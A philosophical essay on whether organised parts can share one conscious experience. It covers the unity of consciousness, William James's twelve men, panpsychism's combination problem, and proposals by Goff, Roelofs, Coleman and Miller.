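# Whether organised parts can have one conscious experience: group minds, the combination problem and quantum theories

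## What it means for many parts to have one experience

Marcel sips tea with madeleine crumbs in it, and in one moment he tastes the cake, feels the warmth of the tea and remembers Combray. If three people each had one of these experiences, nobody would have all three together, as Marcel does. Philosophers call this togetherness the unity of consciousness, and they have long disagreed about what it consists in and what can have it. René Descartes wrote in 1641 that he could not distinguish any parts in his own mind. He held that anything material has parts, so he concluded that the mind is not material. Kant rejected the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts, but it is still puzzling how something with parts can have one experience. A brain consists of billions of cells, and presumably none of them tastes anything. If organising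 cells in the right way gives the whole brain one experience, perhaps organising people, insects, computer parts or particles could give the whole they form one experience too.

The example of Marcel comes from Schwitzgebel and Nelson's (2025) *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, and three definitions go with it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a being has it when there is something it is like to be that being. Two experiences have phenomenal unity when someone has them together, as parts of one experience, so that there is something it is like to have both at once. A subject is whatever has experiences.

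Schwitzgebel and Nelson use a stricter definition to count subjects. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that all go together and that is as large as it can be. If experience A goes with B, B with C and A with C, one subject has all three together. An experience D that goes with nothing else belongs to a second subject. They admit that this usage is unusual. It leaves open whether a subject is the same thing as a person or a body, and one body could in principle contain two subjects.

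### Two analyses of unity

On Bayne and Chalmers's analysis in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Marcel's taste and his feeling of warmth go together because he has a larger experience that takes in both. They call this relation subsumption. One experience subsumes another when what it is like to have the second is an aspect of what it is like to have the first. Every experience also subsumes itself, which prevents a regress. The larger experience already subsumes both itself and the taste, so the two don't need a still larger experience to hold them together. Bayne later turned the idea into the plainer claim that the experiences are parts of the larger one.

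Bayne and Chalmers's Unity Thesis is that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be included in a further experience. They consider this plausible but do not claim to have proved it. The thesis can look trivial, because anyone who is in two states is also in the combination of the two. They reply that experiences differ from beliefs, which need not combine. A person can believe two things without ever putting them together, and then has no third belief with both as its content.

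Dainton (2008), in *Phenomenal Unity*, starts from the link between experiences, which he calls co-consciousness. He takes it to be primitive, meaning that it cannot be analysed further. The taste is co-conscious with the warmth, the warmth with the memory and the memory with the taste, and these links produce Marcel's unified moment. Dainton says that co-consciousness "consists in a relationship between experiences that is itself experienced" (quoted in Mendelovici, 2019, *Panpsychism’s combination problem is a problem for everyone*), so it is not supposed to be a hidden mechanism.

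Dainton reaches this view partly by rejecting rivals, such as the idea that experiences are unified by occupying a single experienced space. In an earlier book he imagined a person whose sights and sounds come from sense organs on a mountain top, while the bodily feelings come from a body swimming at the bottom of the ocean. He thought this person would experience the mountain and the water together in one consciousness, with no spatial relation between them. Revonsuo (2003), in *The Contents of Phenomenal Consciousness*, doubts this. When the two eyes receive incompatible pictures, people see one picture at a time, so he expects that the swimmer would either switch between mountain and sea or merge them into one peculiar world, a mountain top filled with invisible cold liquid. That is a fair guess about human brains, but the spatial account still has a problem, because many experiences have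 no obvious location. Bayne and Chalmers mention melancholy and abstract thought. A sad person who hears a bird singing still experiences the sadness and the song together, though the sadness has no obvious place in the space where the song is heard.

Both analyses have problems. The philosopher Christopher Hill reports that, however hard he tries, he cannot find in himself any single experience that encompasses all his others. It is also unclear how much the talk of parts explains. If any two things make up a third, then one person's experience of a smell and another person's experience of a sound are also parts of something, yet they are not unified. The larger thing therefore has to be an experience, and we may understand what makes it one experience no better than we understand unity itself.

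Critics of Dainton complain that he names the phenomenon without explaining it. Revonsuo wants an explanation from outside experience, in the workings of the brain. *The identity of experiences and the identity of the subject*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that co-consciousness presupposes a subject common to the linked experiences, and so cannot be what makes them belong to one subject. Revonsuo's complaint has more force against Dainton's claim that experience unifies itself, with no need to look beyond it, than against co-consciousness as such. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a relation can be primitive in experiential terms and still have a neural or functional basis.

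The choice of analysis affects what one should look for in a group. On Dainton's analysis, one would ask whether co-consciousness could link one member's experience to another's. On Bayne and Chalmers's, one would ask whether there is a further experience that includes what the members experience. Bayne and Chalmers also raise the possibility that the total experience is more basic than its parts, and that the taste and the warmth are only aspects of it. In that case, combining small experiences would be the wrong way to get a large one, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to build minds out of smaller ones.

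### Two kinds of binding

Neuroscientists use the word "binding" for the way the brain combines features of an object. Different parts of the visual cortex may represent colour and shape, and the brain has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Otherwise a person looking at a red square and a blue circle might report a red circle and a blue square. Bayne and Chalmers call this processing task a sort of engineering problem, and machines can solve versions of it. A sorting machine with a camera can pick red squares off a conveyor belt, but few people suppose that the machine has conscious experience.

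Phenomenal binding is the joining of separately processed contents into one experience. Someone could fully explain how the brain matches red to square and still not have explained why anyone experiences a red square. In the narrow use of the term, the contents concern a single object, like the redness and squareness of the square. In a wider use, they can concern different things, as Marcel's taste and his memory do. Mendelovici's example is the sight of a red square and the thought that two and two make four.

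A 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling suggests that joint use and joint experience don't always occur together in people either. Sperling flashed a grid of three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the grid had vanished, a tone told viewers which row to report, and they got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they managed about 4.5 of the twelve letters. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that each row was available for report but the rows were not available together. Yet there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked sharp or hazy. Bayne and Chalmers allow for other readings, including that viewers may have had all the letters available together and lost most of them while reporting. But if their own reading is even coherent, a failure to use two contents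 together does not prove a failure to experience them together. The sorting machine is a reason not to infer joint experience from joint use. Both cautions matter when an observer has only behaviour to go on.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether a system as a whole has experience is a different question from how many subjects it contains. A full football stadium contains tens of thousands of subjects, even if the stadium itself has no experience. Whether the experience in a system is unified is a third question. Even if a brain clearly produces experience, one could still ask whether the visual and auditory experiences it produces are ever part of a single experience.

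Some definitions of "subject" make the Unity Thesis trivially true. If a subject is just a bundle of experiences that go together, then every subject's experience is unified by definition. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) makes the stronger claim that every plausible definition has this result. We can avoid the problem by asking whether a body, a brain or a country has unified experience, because we can identify each of these without first deciding which experiences go together.

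We can count subjects by counting bundles of experiences that go together, but only if the bundles don't overlap. The philosopher Susan Hurley considered a case in which an experience of red goes with a feeling of heat, and the same experience of red goes with a feeling of dizziness, but the heat and the dizziness don't go with each other. The two bundles share the experience of red, so it is unclear whether there are two subjects or one subject whose experiences are not fully unified. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such a case is impossible and perhaps incoherent.

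Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that cases of this general kind are possible and that the number of subjects in them need not be a whole number. They illustrate this with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely to its other parts. In one example, seven receiving parts form two clusters, one of three and one of four. Some information reaches all seven parts, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches just one part in each. The theory doesn't specify where one subject with gaps becomes two subjects who share a lot. They think most naturalistic theories leave this boundary similarly open. The one exception is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure and always gives a whole number of subjects. They count this against the theory, because it means that a tiny change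 in structure can produce a large jump in the number of subjects.

Their argument depends on the expectation that if the physical basis of consciousness comes in degrees, the number of subjects will be just as imprecise. That is reasonable, but someone convinced enough that experiences are either had together or not, with nothing in between, will give up the expectation before that conviction.

### Functional organisation, materialism and classical physics

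An adding machine can be made of brass wheels or transistors. Either way, it is an adding machine because pressing certain keys causes certain inner states, which together with the next key presses cause a certain display. Functional organisation is this pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, described without regard to what the parts are made of. Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mental state. According to a functionalist about pain, a system is in pain when damage causes a certain inner state that in turn causes wincing, complaint and efforts to make that state stop, provided the pattern is rich enough. The system could be made of neurons or silicon chips.

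Materialism is a view about what the world consists of. Materialists, or physicalists, hold that consciousness is nothing more than some arrangement of physical things that have no experience themselves. Many functionalists are materialists, but a materialist can reject functionalism. She may think that experience depends on some chemical or electrical property of neurons, and that a silicon copy of her brain that functioned in exactly the same way would feel nothing.

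A classical system is one that pre-quantum physics describes, in which the complete state of the whole consists of definite states of its parts. In Newton's physics, for example, a list of the masses, positions and velocities of all the molecules in a box of gas gives the complete state of the gas at that moment, and its pressure and temperature follow from the list. Quantum physics allows wholes for which no such list exists. The standard example is a pair of entangled particles, which can have a definite joint state although neither has a definite state of its own.

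"Functional" applies to a way of describing a system, and "classical" applies to the physics the system obeys. The two are easily confused because an ordinary digital computer is the stock example of both. A quantum computer is not classical, but it has a functional organisation. It takes an input, passes through a series of states that lead one to the next, and delivers an output, and engineers can run the same algorithm on superconducting circuits or trapped ions. The electric field in a room, as nineteenth-century physics describes it, is classical and continuous, and a physicist can specify it completely by giving its strength and direction at every point, without mentioning any function it performs.

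Showing that functional organisation cannot account for Marcel's unified moment would therefore not establish that quantum physics can, because a classical field or some other physical feature of the brain might account for it. Functionalism is also compatible with the brain being a quantum computer, because the quantum computation could be the functional organisation that matters. A classical field is one thing in the sense that it has no gaps, but its state still consists of the states of its regions. If unity requires a whole whose state is more than the states of its parts, a classical field cannot provide it.

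Philosophers and scientists use different cases to examine different claims. William James's example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence is about whether separate experiences can ever add up to one. Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and panpsychists, who think that some fundamental physical things have experience, have to answer it for particles. The example of China's population organised like a brain tests functionalism, and the example of the United States tests whether materialists can consistently deny that a country has experience. Stories of conscious beings that live inside other conscious beings challenge the rule that no subject may have other subjects as parts. Split brains and twins joined at the head are real cases relevant to how the connections between parts affect the number of subjects. Dividing one computation between two computers tests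 whether a pattern of processing can by itself determine where one experience ends and another begins. The proposals about entangled particles and electromagnetic fields depend on the claim that only a physical whole can have a unified experience. Researchers have used experiments on anaesthesia in rats to look for evidence that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, play the part in consciousness that one quantum theory gives them.

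## William James's twelve men and the combination problem

William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, imagined twelve men, each of whom learns one word of a twelve-word sentence. The men stand in a row or crowd together, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. James concluded that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. He added that people talk about the spirit of the age or public opinion, but know that these are figures of speech and that there is no mind besides those of the individuals.

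James was attacking what he called the mind-stuff theory. Some of his contemporaries reasoned that evolution only rearranges materials that were there from the start, so a brain is just old atoms in new positions. Consciousness would then be an exception, something new that appeared late. Saying that the first consciousness was very faint doesn't solve the problem. James compared this to a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate child by saying that it was a very small one. To avoid the exception, these writers supposed that every atom had a speck of consciousness from the beginning, and that the specks merged into larger minds as the atoms gathered into brains. Many panpsychists today hold a similar view.

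The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought he had evidence that feelings merge. We hear up to about sixteen taps a second as separate taps, and faster tapping as one continuous tone. Spencer inferred that the experience of the tone consists of many tiny experiences. James replied that the merging could take place in the nerves, before there is any experience. A frog's muscle twitches at each electric shock when its nerve is shocked slowly, but rapid shocks produce a single steady contraction. Thousands of pulses of air could likewise produce one slow process in the brain, and the tone would accompany that process as a whole.

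James's students objected that the taste of lemonade consists of the tastes of lemon and sugar. He answered that the drink contains lemon and sugar, but its taste is a new one that resembles both of theirs without containing them. He also pointed out that damage to the pathways between a man's auditory centre and the rest of his cortex cuts off the words he hears from his other ideas. He argued that if feelings could combine by themselves, such damage should make no difference.

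### The hundred-and-first feeling

This shows only that Spencer's evidence doesn't establish that feelings combine, not that they can't. James's main argument is more general. He argues that however closely a hundred feelings are packed together, each remains "shut in its own skin, windowless", ignorant of what the others are. If a consciousness belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact. The hundred feelings might bring it about through some curious physical law, but it would not consist of them, and nobody could deduce it from them.

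He supports this partly with a claim about sums of any kind:

1. Things never add themselves up. A sum exists only for an observer who takes the things together, or as their joint effect on something else.
2. An experience exists in being felt by whoever has it, and it needs no observer to make it one experience.
3. Therefore no single experience is a sum of other experiences.

Muscle fibres pull together only because they share a tendon, and a hundred fibres cut loose from it would contract without any joint result. A spectator sees a statue as one thing, but an ant crawling over it may perceive only a heap of marble. James says that even water is not a new thing with new properties. In his view, it is only the old hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its properties are their joint effects on our senses and on other substances.

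James's claim about sums is hard to accept. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016), Chalmers remarks that James gives little support for it, and that most philosophers think molecules exist whether or not anything registers them. Someone who agrees with those philosophers can reject the first premise without giving anything up.

James has another argument that doesn't depend on doubts about molecules. Someone who thinks of *a* and *b* together is thinking of both, but when two people think of them separately, the one thinking of *a* is not thinking of *b*. So the pair of thoughts is not the same thing as the combined thought, just as the square of *a* plus the square of *b* is not the square of their sum. By the same reasoning, twelve thoughts of one word each are not the same thing as one thought of all twelve words.

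I find nothing wrong with that argument, but it shows only that the combined thought is not identical with the separate thoughts. The separate thoughts might still give rise to a combined one. James says in a footnote that he never meant to deny that a higher mental state may emerge when lower ones come together, and he thinks that one does. His statement that the twelve men produce no consciousness of the sentence therefore goes beyond the argument, and he relies on his readers to find it obvious.

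### Three problems under one name

The philosopher William Seager named the combination problem in 1995, and Chalmers later divided it into three problems. One of these, the subject problem, is how small subjects could make up a large one. Suppose each particle in Marcel's brain has some faint experience. His brain would then contain an enormous number of subjects, and we would still have to explain why Marcel is a subject too. According to the summary at PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, philosophers generally regard this as the worst of the three for panpsychists.

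The quality problem is how the qualities of small experiences could yield the qualities we know, such as the look of red. A person who is aware of red and white at the same place plausibly sees pink, but if one particle is aware of red and another of white, it doesn't follow that anything is aware of pink.

The structure problem concerns how experience is arranged. A view of a room has a left and a right, nearer and farther things, and colours that resemble each other more or less. The viewer's brain has a quite different layout. If the experiences of particles have the same structure as the particles' physical properties, we would expect them to add up to something structured like a brain, not like a view of a room. Chalmers considers this one of the more powerful arguments against the kind of panpsychism he takes most seriously. He also warns that a solution to one of the three problems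 may be incompatible with the solutions to the others.

The palette problem is a sharper version of the quality problem. Physics describes the world with a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each of these goes with one basic quality of experience, those few qualities have to produce every colour, smell, pain and feeling of jealousy. Chalmers doesn't think this is decisive, because physicists have found that a few basic physical properties can generate a huge variety of things.

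The boundary problem, which Chalmers credits to Gregg Rosenberg, is to explain why a subject's experience stops where it does. The particles in Marcel's brain interact with each other, but they also interact with his skull, and his skull interacts with the air. If interaction is enough to join experiences, they should all form one gigantic subject. If it isn't, something else has to determine which particles contribute to Marcel. Roelofs, in the blog post *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, argues that panpsychists should not restrict combination at all, so that a table and all the air in a room have consciousness too. Panpsychists who accept this don't have to say which collections are conscious, but they still have to explain why Marcel's experience includes his tea and excludes whatever the table experiences.

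### All the small subjects without the large one

It is easy to imagine James's twelve men with their twelve thoughts and no thirteenth thinker. Chalmers, who draws on earlier work by Philip Goff, turns this into an argument:

1. For any group of subjects with certain experiences, we can conceive of those subjects having those experiences while no other subject exists.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
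3. So the existence of a group of subjects never guarantees the existence of a further subject.
4. If our experience is nothing over and above the experiences of particles, the particles' experiences must guarantee ours.
5. So our experience is something over and above the experiences of particles.

A panpsychist may object that particles in a brain also have positions and exert forces on each other, and that these relations help make up the large subject. Chalmers allows her to include these relations, but he thinks we can still conceive of a being whose particles have all the physical relations and small experiences of those in Marcel's brain, with no subject who tastes the tea. He calls such a being a panpsychist zombie.

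The name refers to an older argument against materialism. An ordinary zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. Many philosophers find such a creature conceivable, infer that it is possible, and conclude that physical facts alone don't guarantee experience. Many panpsychists rejected materialism for this reason, so they can't easily reply that something conceivable may still be impossible. Materialists could say the same about ordinary zombies.

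Panpsychists would do better to deny that the two kinds of zombie are equally conceivable. Physics describes structure and change, and Mendelovici argues that we can see that more structure and change would never entail experience. But we know almost nothing about the experiences of particles, so we may be mistaken in believing that we can conceive of panpsychist zombies, just as a person who knows little geometry may wrongly believe he can conceive of a right-angled triangle that violates Pythagoras's theorem.

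Chalmers concedes something like this about a related argument, which he calls highly inconclusive because we know so little about what quarks' experiences would be like. The argument concerns Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact in a black-and-white room. Even if she also learned what it is like to be a quark, it may seem that she still wouldn't know what it is like to see red.

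Ignorance of this kind helps more with the quality problem than with the subject problem. Whatever a quark's experience is like, it seems the quark could have it without any larger subject existing. Siddharth S, in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?* (2024), connects James's argument with two features that human subjects seem to have: each is a genuine unity, not one thing merely by convention, and none can have another's particular experience. He admits that he has no rigorous defence of either claim. But he argues that human subjects are the only ones we know directly, so anyone who believes in subjects without these features has to explain what they would be like. He thinks naming a relation that would join small subjects into a large one isn't enough, because we first need to understand how a subject could have subjects as parts.

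The attraction of panpsychism was that it promised to make the origin of our minds intelligible, and it loses that advantage over materialism if it leaves an explanatory gap of its own. Coleman notes in *Mental Chemistry: Combination for Panpsychists* (2012) that panpsychists regard their gap as the smaller one, since they have to combine experiences, while materialists have to get experience from things that have none.

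The argument does not refute a panpsychist who gives up the claim that our experience is nothing over and above the experiences of particles. She can say that a law of nature produces a new subject when particles come together in the right way, much like James's curious physical law. Panprotopsychists have no small subjects to combine, because they hold that fundamental things have properties that are not experiences but can constitute experience. Coleman, in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, defends a version on which the world fundamentally consists of qualities like the ones we experience, except that nobody experiences them. He still has to explain how a subject comes to experience such qualities.

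### Whether everyone has a combination problem

Mendelovici argues that panpsychists aren't the only ones who need to explain how mental things combine. Marcel's taste and his memory occur together in one experience, and nobody has explained how, whether or not they think particles are conscious. Thoughts raise a similar problem. Thinking that Lisa loves Sally and thinking that Sally loves Lisa combine the same ideas of Lisa, loving and Sally, so the ideas alone don't determine which thought a person has. Mendelovici concludes that ordinary minds already contain the kind of combination panpsychists need, in which mental things form something more than a collection.

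An obvious objection is that Marcel is one subject throughout. When his taste joins his memory, no smaller subject goes on existing inside him, whereas the particles are supposed to remain subjects after they combine. Mendelovici has two replies. The panpsychist could say that small subjects cease to exist when they combine. Or the taste could be had twice, once by Marcel together with the memory and once by a smaller subject who has only the taste. Marcel would notice no difference, so his experience is not evidence against the smaller subject, but it is not evidence for one either. Few people who are not already panpsychists will want to accept such extra subjects, so the second reply is unlikely to convince them that they share the panpsychists' difficulty.

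Mendelovici also looks for a counterpart to the problem of new qualities. A novice wine taster gradually comes to taste things she couldn't before, and these new tastes are related to her old ones. Everyone has to explain how this happens. A functionalist might say that the new tastes get their character from their causes and effects, without any old tastes as ingredients. Mendelovici replies that panpsychists could also say that functional relations do the combining. She doubts that this explanation works for anybody, because a symmetrical pattern of causes and effects would fit two different sets of qualities equally well. This is the weakest of her comparisons, and she allows that simple new qualities may be the hardest part of the problem for panpsychists.

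She argues that mental combination happens, so it must have an explanation, and since we don't have one, we must be ignorant of some important facts about it. She calls this the ignorance hypothesis. It implies that we can't rule out that the experiences of particles could combine into ours.

James would deny that Marcel's taste and memory combine, because on his view, as on the one that Bayne and Chalmers raised, they are only aspects of one experience. Mendelovici answers that panpsychists can say the same, for instance by treating the whole universe as one experience of which ours are aspects. They can, but they then give up the plan that created the problem, which was to build our minds out of the minds of particles. Her argument has most force against people who think that a unified experience has smaller experiences as its parts.

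### The materialist's reply

A materialist can say that her theory never had any small experiences to combine. A whole may have experience although none of its parts do, just as a crowd can block a road that no one person could block. James defends this kind of reasoning well in his reply to Leibniz. Leibniz had argued that we must perceive each wave a little in order to hear the roar of the sea, because a hundred thousand nothings cannot add up to something. James called this a fallacy. If it takes a pound to tip a balance, one ounce alone doesn't tip it at all, although it contributes once the other fifteen are there. In the same way, each wave may affect the nerves without causing any experience, and each neuron may contribute to an experience without having one.

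This removes the panpsychist's version of the subject problem, but the materialist still has to explain why a whole brain's activity involves experience when a whole liver's presumably doesn't. Mendelovici cites Roelofs's point that a combination problem also arises for any materialist who says that two conscious things belong to a larger conscious system whose consciousness depends entirely on theirs.

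James thought materialists faced the same problem. If a sum exists only for something that registers it, then a brain is not one thing. Only the molecules exist, and "brain" is our name for how they look to us when they occupy certain positions. A single experience would then have no single physical thing to correspond to. He considered the idea that consciousness belongs to one master cell on which all the others act, but anatomists had found no such cell, and a cell is itself a collection of molecules. He admitted that a soul seemed to him the least illogical option, but in the end he did without it and settled for recording which states of consciousness accompany which states of the brain.

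A functionalist can answer that a pattern of causes and effects doesn't need a spectator. A heart pumps blood even if nobody thinks of its cells as a heart, and neurons make one another fire even if nobody is watching. On this view, the neurons only have to affect one another in the right way, and the brain need not be one thing in any further sense. People who find this unsatisfying and want a physical whole that is more than its parts sometimes look for it in quantum physics.

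### Combining experiences and combining functions

Each man in James's story thinks of his own word, and his thought has no effect on the others. Suppose instead that the men pass slips of paper to each other, following rules good enough that anyone who hands in a question about the sentence gets a sensible answer. The men are now parts of one functional system. James's objection applies if someone says that their twelve thoughts have merged into a single thought of the sentence, because that would mean combining several experiences into one.

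A functionalist who wonders whether the system has an experience looks instead at who passes which slip to whom, and when. The system works the same way whether the men are bored or enjoying themselves, as long as they pass the same slips. She could replace all twelve with machines that feel nothing. The men's conscious thoughts help cause them to pass the slips, since they have to read and follow the rules, but the thoughts matter to her only as causes.

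James quotes an example from the philosopher Franz Brentano that illustrates the difference. A blind man hears sounds and a deaf man sees colours, and neither can compare a sound with a colour. Brentano says they couldn't do it together either, even if they shared a house for life or their bodies were grown together. This is plausible as a claim about experience, but the two men could easily sort a box of painted bells. The deaf man presses a lever when a bell is red, the blind man presses one when it rings high, and a machine keeps the bells for which both levers go down. The men and the machine use colour and sound together, although neither man experiences both. Whether a vastly more complicated arrangement could have an experience as a whole is a question about its organisation, which we can't answer from the experiences of the two men.

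When we apply the conceivability argument to an organised group, it becomes the ordinary zombie argument. We can conceive of twelve men passing slips and answering questions without forming a group mind, but we can also conceive of twelve machines, or billions of neurons, working together without forming a mind. It therefore makes no difference to the argument that the men have minds of their own. A materialist who rejects the zombie argument for brains cannot use it against groups. She needs some other reason to deny that people could make up a conscious group, such as a rule that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts.

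## How particles with experience could form one mind

Physicists can describe what an electron does. Its mass makes it resist acceleration and attract other things with mass, and its negative charge makes it repel other negative charges. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff argues that physics leaves us ignorant of what the electron is apart from this behaviour. All we know for certain about the inner nature of matter is that some of it, such as a living human being, has experience. The rest might have a wholly unknown nature, or its nature might also be a form of experience. Goff finds the second option simpler, and wants to "colour in the rest of the world with the same pen".

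Many people find the idea of conscious electrons absurd. Goff replies that relativity and our descent from apes also struck people as absurd. He admits that no observation supports panpsychism, but he thinks it is the most elegant theory that fits the existence of consciousness, much as special relativity is the most elegant theory that fits measurements of the speed of light. This comparison makes panpsychism look better supported than it is, because special relativity also made predictions that experimenters could test. Goff's argument also depends on rejecting the view that an electron is nothing more than what it does.

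Thomas Nagel had a different reason for taking panpsychism seriously, which Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, sets out as four claims: consciousness is real; the properties of a complex system come from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another; physical properties don't imply experience; and any piece of matter can turn into any other, so brains contain no special ingredient. Together, these claims imply that all matter has something of experience in it.

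Panpsychists who follow Nagel can't accept that human minds appear as something new when particles come together, because they attribute experience to particles to avoid that conclusion. Goff can accept it because he only wants to know what matter is in itself. He says his case for panpsychism works whether or not human minds are something over and above the experiences of particles.

In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman (2014) discusses an example that helps to compare the proposals. One tiny subject, Red, experiences only red, and another, Blue, experiences only blue. Suppose that together they make up the part of Marcel's brain that is active when he looks at a purple iris. A panpsychist has to explain how Marcel comes to see purple.

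### A relation that bonds subjects

Goff agrees that Red and Blue could exist, with just the experiences they have, and no third subject. But he thinks this shows only that their existence alone doesn't guarantee one. Similarly, a heap of engine parts is not an engine, but the parts become one when a mechanic assembles them properly. If Red stood in the right relation to Blue, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding, perhaps there would have to be a third subject. On his proposal, Red still sees red and Blue still sees blue, and because they are bonded there is also Marcel, who sees purple.

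Goff doesn't claim to understand the bonding relation. We can't see it by examining a brain, because subjects don't look like subjects from outside. We can't find it by introspection either, because each of us can introspect only one subject, and we would need at least two to observe how they are related. Physics describes only mathematical and causal relations, and Chalmers's panpsychist zombies have all of those too. So we should expect to be ignorant of the bonding relation if it exists, but we would be equally ignorant if it didn't.

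In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Coleman objects that the relation alone is supposed to explain how the subjects combine. Chemists can explain why hydrogen bonds with oxygen, because hydrogen holds its electron loosely and oxygen has room in its outer shell. But nothing about Red and Blue suggests that they could bond. Philosophers introduced the relation because they couldn't see how subjects would combine without it. If we may suppose a relation that produces Marcel from Red and Blue, we may as well suppose one that produces him from patches of red and blue that nobody experiences, and then there is no need to give the particles experience.

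According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism*, Goff answers that experience in particles still gives us a positive idea of what matter is in itself. This is a good answer for someone who became a panpsychist for that reason, but it doesn't help a follower of Nagel, who wanted the experiences of particles to explain ours.

Dainton and Miller try to make the relation less mysterious by identifying it with co-consciousness, which we all know from our own experience. It is the relation between Marcel's taste of cake and his feeling of warmth. But Coleman points out that two experiences are co-conscious only if somebody has both. If we heard that two men had been "co-punched", we would want to know who punched them. Likewise, we still need to know where the subject who has both experiences comes from. Siddharth S adds that we have only ever known co-consciousness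 between experiences of a single subject.

Miller replied in 2022 that we do observe this relation between subjects. He thinks large parts of a person are subjects who have some of that person's experiences, so someone who introspects already observes how different subjects are related. As Siddharth S says, this is true only if people consist of smaller subjects, which is what Miller needed to show.

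### Subjects that share experiences

In Goff's account, bonded subjects produce a further subject with its own experience. In the book *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs instead proposes that the larger subject has the very same experiences as the smaller ones. The proposal relies mainly on two principles. First, whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that experience too. Second, at least one of the basic physical relations between particles also unifies their experiences. On this view, Marcel has Red's experience of red and Blue's experience of blue, and he has them together. They are so thoroughly blended that he can't tell them apart, and he experiences the blend as purple.

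Schwitzgebel (2021), in a review of the book, explains the idea with Roelofs's comparison to mass. If a man weighs 70 kilos and his brain weighs 1.5, nobody has to explain how both weights can exist, because the 1.5 kilos are part of the 70. In Roelofs's view, an electron's experience is likewise part of ours, though it would be extremely simple, perhaps a vague sense of "something" outside that attracts or repels the electron.

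Roelofs's view also avoids a problem about merging minds. Suppose surgeons connect two people's brains bit by bit over several months, until there is one brain with one ordinary mind. It is hard to believe that a single tiny connection turned two minds into one, but also hard to say what one and a half minds would be. Because Roelofs's view puts no restriction on combination, it implies that the two brains together were already a subject before the surgery. The operation changes only how well integrated that subject is. The view therefore doesn't need the fractional subjects that Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept, but it implies an enormous number of extra subjects.

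According to Coleman's *Mental Chemistry*, Goff once argued that if introspection shows us what our experience is really like, it should reveal the experiences of the billions of particles that would make it up. Roelofs replies that introspection isn't fine enough to separate them. That seems reasonable, since people often can't pick out the ingredients of a sauce, and those are far fewer than the particles in a brain.

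Miller describes a more serious difficulty, which applies to any view on which subjects are parts of subjects. Red is a separate subject because its experience of red doesn't go with any other experience. Marcel's experience of red goes with blue. If these are one and the same experience, it both goes with blue and doesn't. Miller's argument uses two claims:

1. Unity can't extend past the boundary of a subject's experience, and there can't be such a boundary inside a unified experience.
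2. A subject's experience must be unified and must have a boundary.

If both claims are true, no subject can be part of another.

The problem remains even if Red and Blue change when they combine, so that they see purple too. As Coleman points out, there would then be three experiences of purple, and Marcel's single point of view can't consist of the other two experiences.

Miller's solution is to distinguish absolute unity from relative unity. The red could then be unified with the blue relative to Marcel but not relative to Red. This is no more contradictory than a house being north of one town and south of another. Roelofs makes a similar point about the common belief that nobody else can have my particular experiences, which may be true of people who are wholly separate but false of subjects who overlap. Schwitzgebel, who is not a panpsychist, finds this exception plausible for subjects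 who share part of a brain.

Siddharth S objects that these replies assume subjects can overlap, when he wants an explanation of how that is possible. Goff and Roelofs concede in a joint paper that they can't establish that experiences can be shared. Showing that the idea need not contradict itself would still be enough to answer an objection that it does.

The reply does require a loose notion of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson count only the largest bundle as a subject, so Red stops being a subject once its red is bundled with Marcel's blue.

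### Subjects that cease to exist when they combine

Some panpsychists would welcome that result. Seager, as quoted by Coleman, suggests that when small subjects combine, they may end up "infusing their properties into the whole and by so doing effacing themselves". Red and Blue would then no longer exist when Marcel sees the iris. Marcel would be the only subject, experiencing purple, and Miller's difficulty would not arise because no subject would be part of another.

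Philosophers call this fusion, and Coleman argues that it abandons the explanation panpsychists promised. When two waves in the sea meet and form a bigger one, the small waves are gone, but we understand what happened because the water is still there. Fusion of subjects has nothing that corresponds to the water. If Red and Blue consisted of some deeper stuff, that stuff would explain Marcel's experience, and we wouldn't need Red and Blue. Otherwise, the appearance of Marcel is simply a new fact that follows from a law.

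A panpsychist could reply that it is less surprising for a mind to come from other minds than from matter without experience. Coleman answers that a property either derives from the properties of the parts or doesn't, and that similarity between the parts and the whole makes no difference. A materialist who accepts that experience just appears in complex brains needs a law of the same kind, but doesn't have to suppose that electrons are conscious. He grants that this argument doesn't affect people who are panpsychists because they want to know the inner nature of matter.

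The electrons in Marcel's brain keep their mass and charge, which is another problem for fusion. If an electron's experience is what the electron is in itself, the electron can't lose that experience and remain the same kind of thing. A defender of fusion would have to say that the particles also merge into a single physical thing, which some quantum versions of panpsychism allow.

### Qualities that nobody experiences

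Coleman's own solution, which Chalmers named panqualityism, is to keep the red and the blue as unexperienced qualities and deny that the small subjects exist. He then has to explain how the qualities combine and how Marcel becomes aware of the result.

Even without subjects, it isn't obvious how red and blue could make purple. If both survive, we might expect a patch of red beside a patch of blue. Coleman compares the process to mixing red and white paint to make pink. The qualities have to come together in one place, where each survives as its contribution to the result, so removing the red would also remove the pink. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because the grains of pigment in mixed paint lie side by side, and the mixture looks pink because our eyes don't resolve them. Coleman needs the qualities themselves to merge, whether or not anyone is looking.

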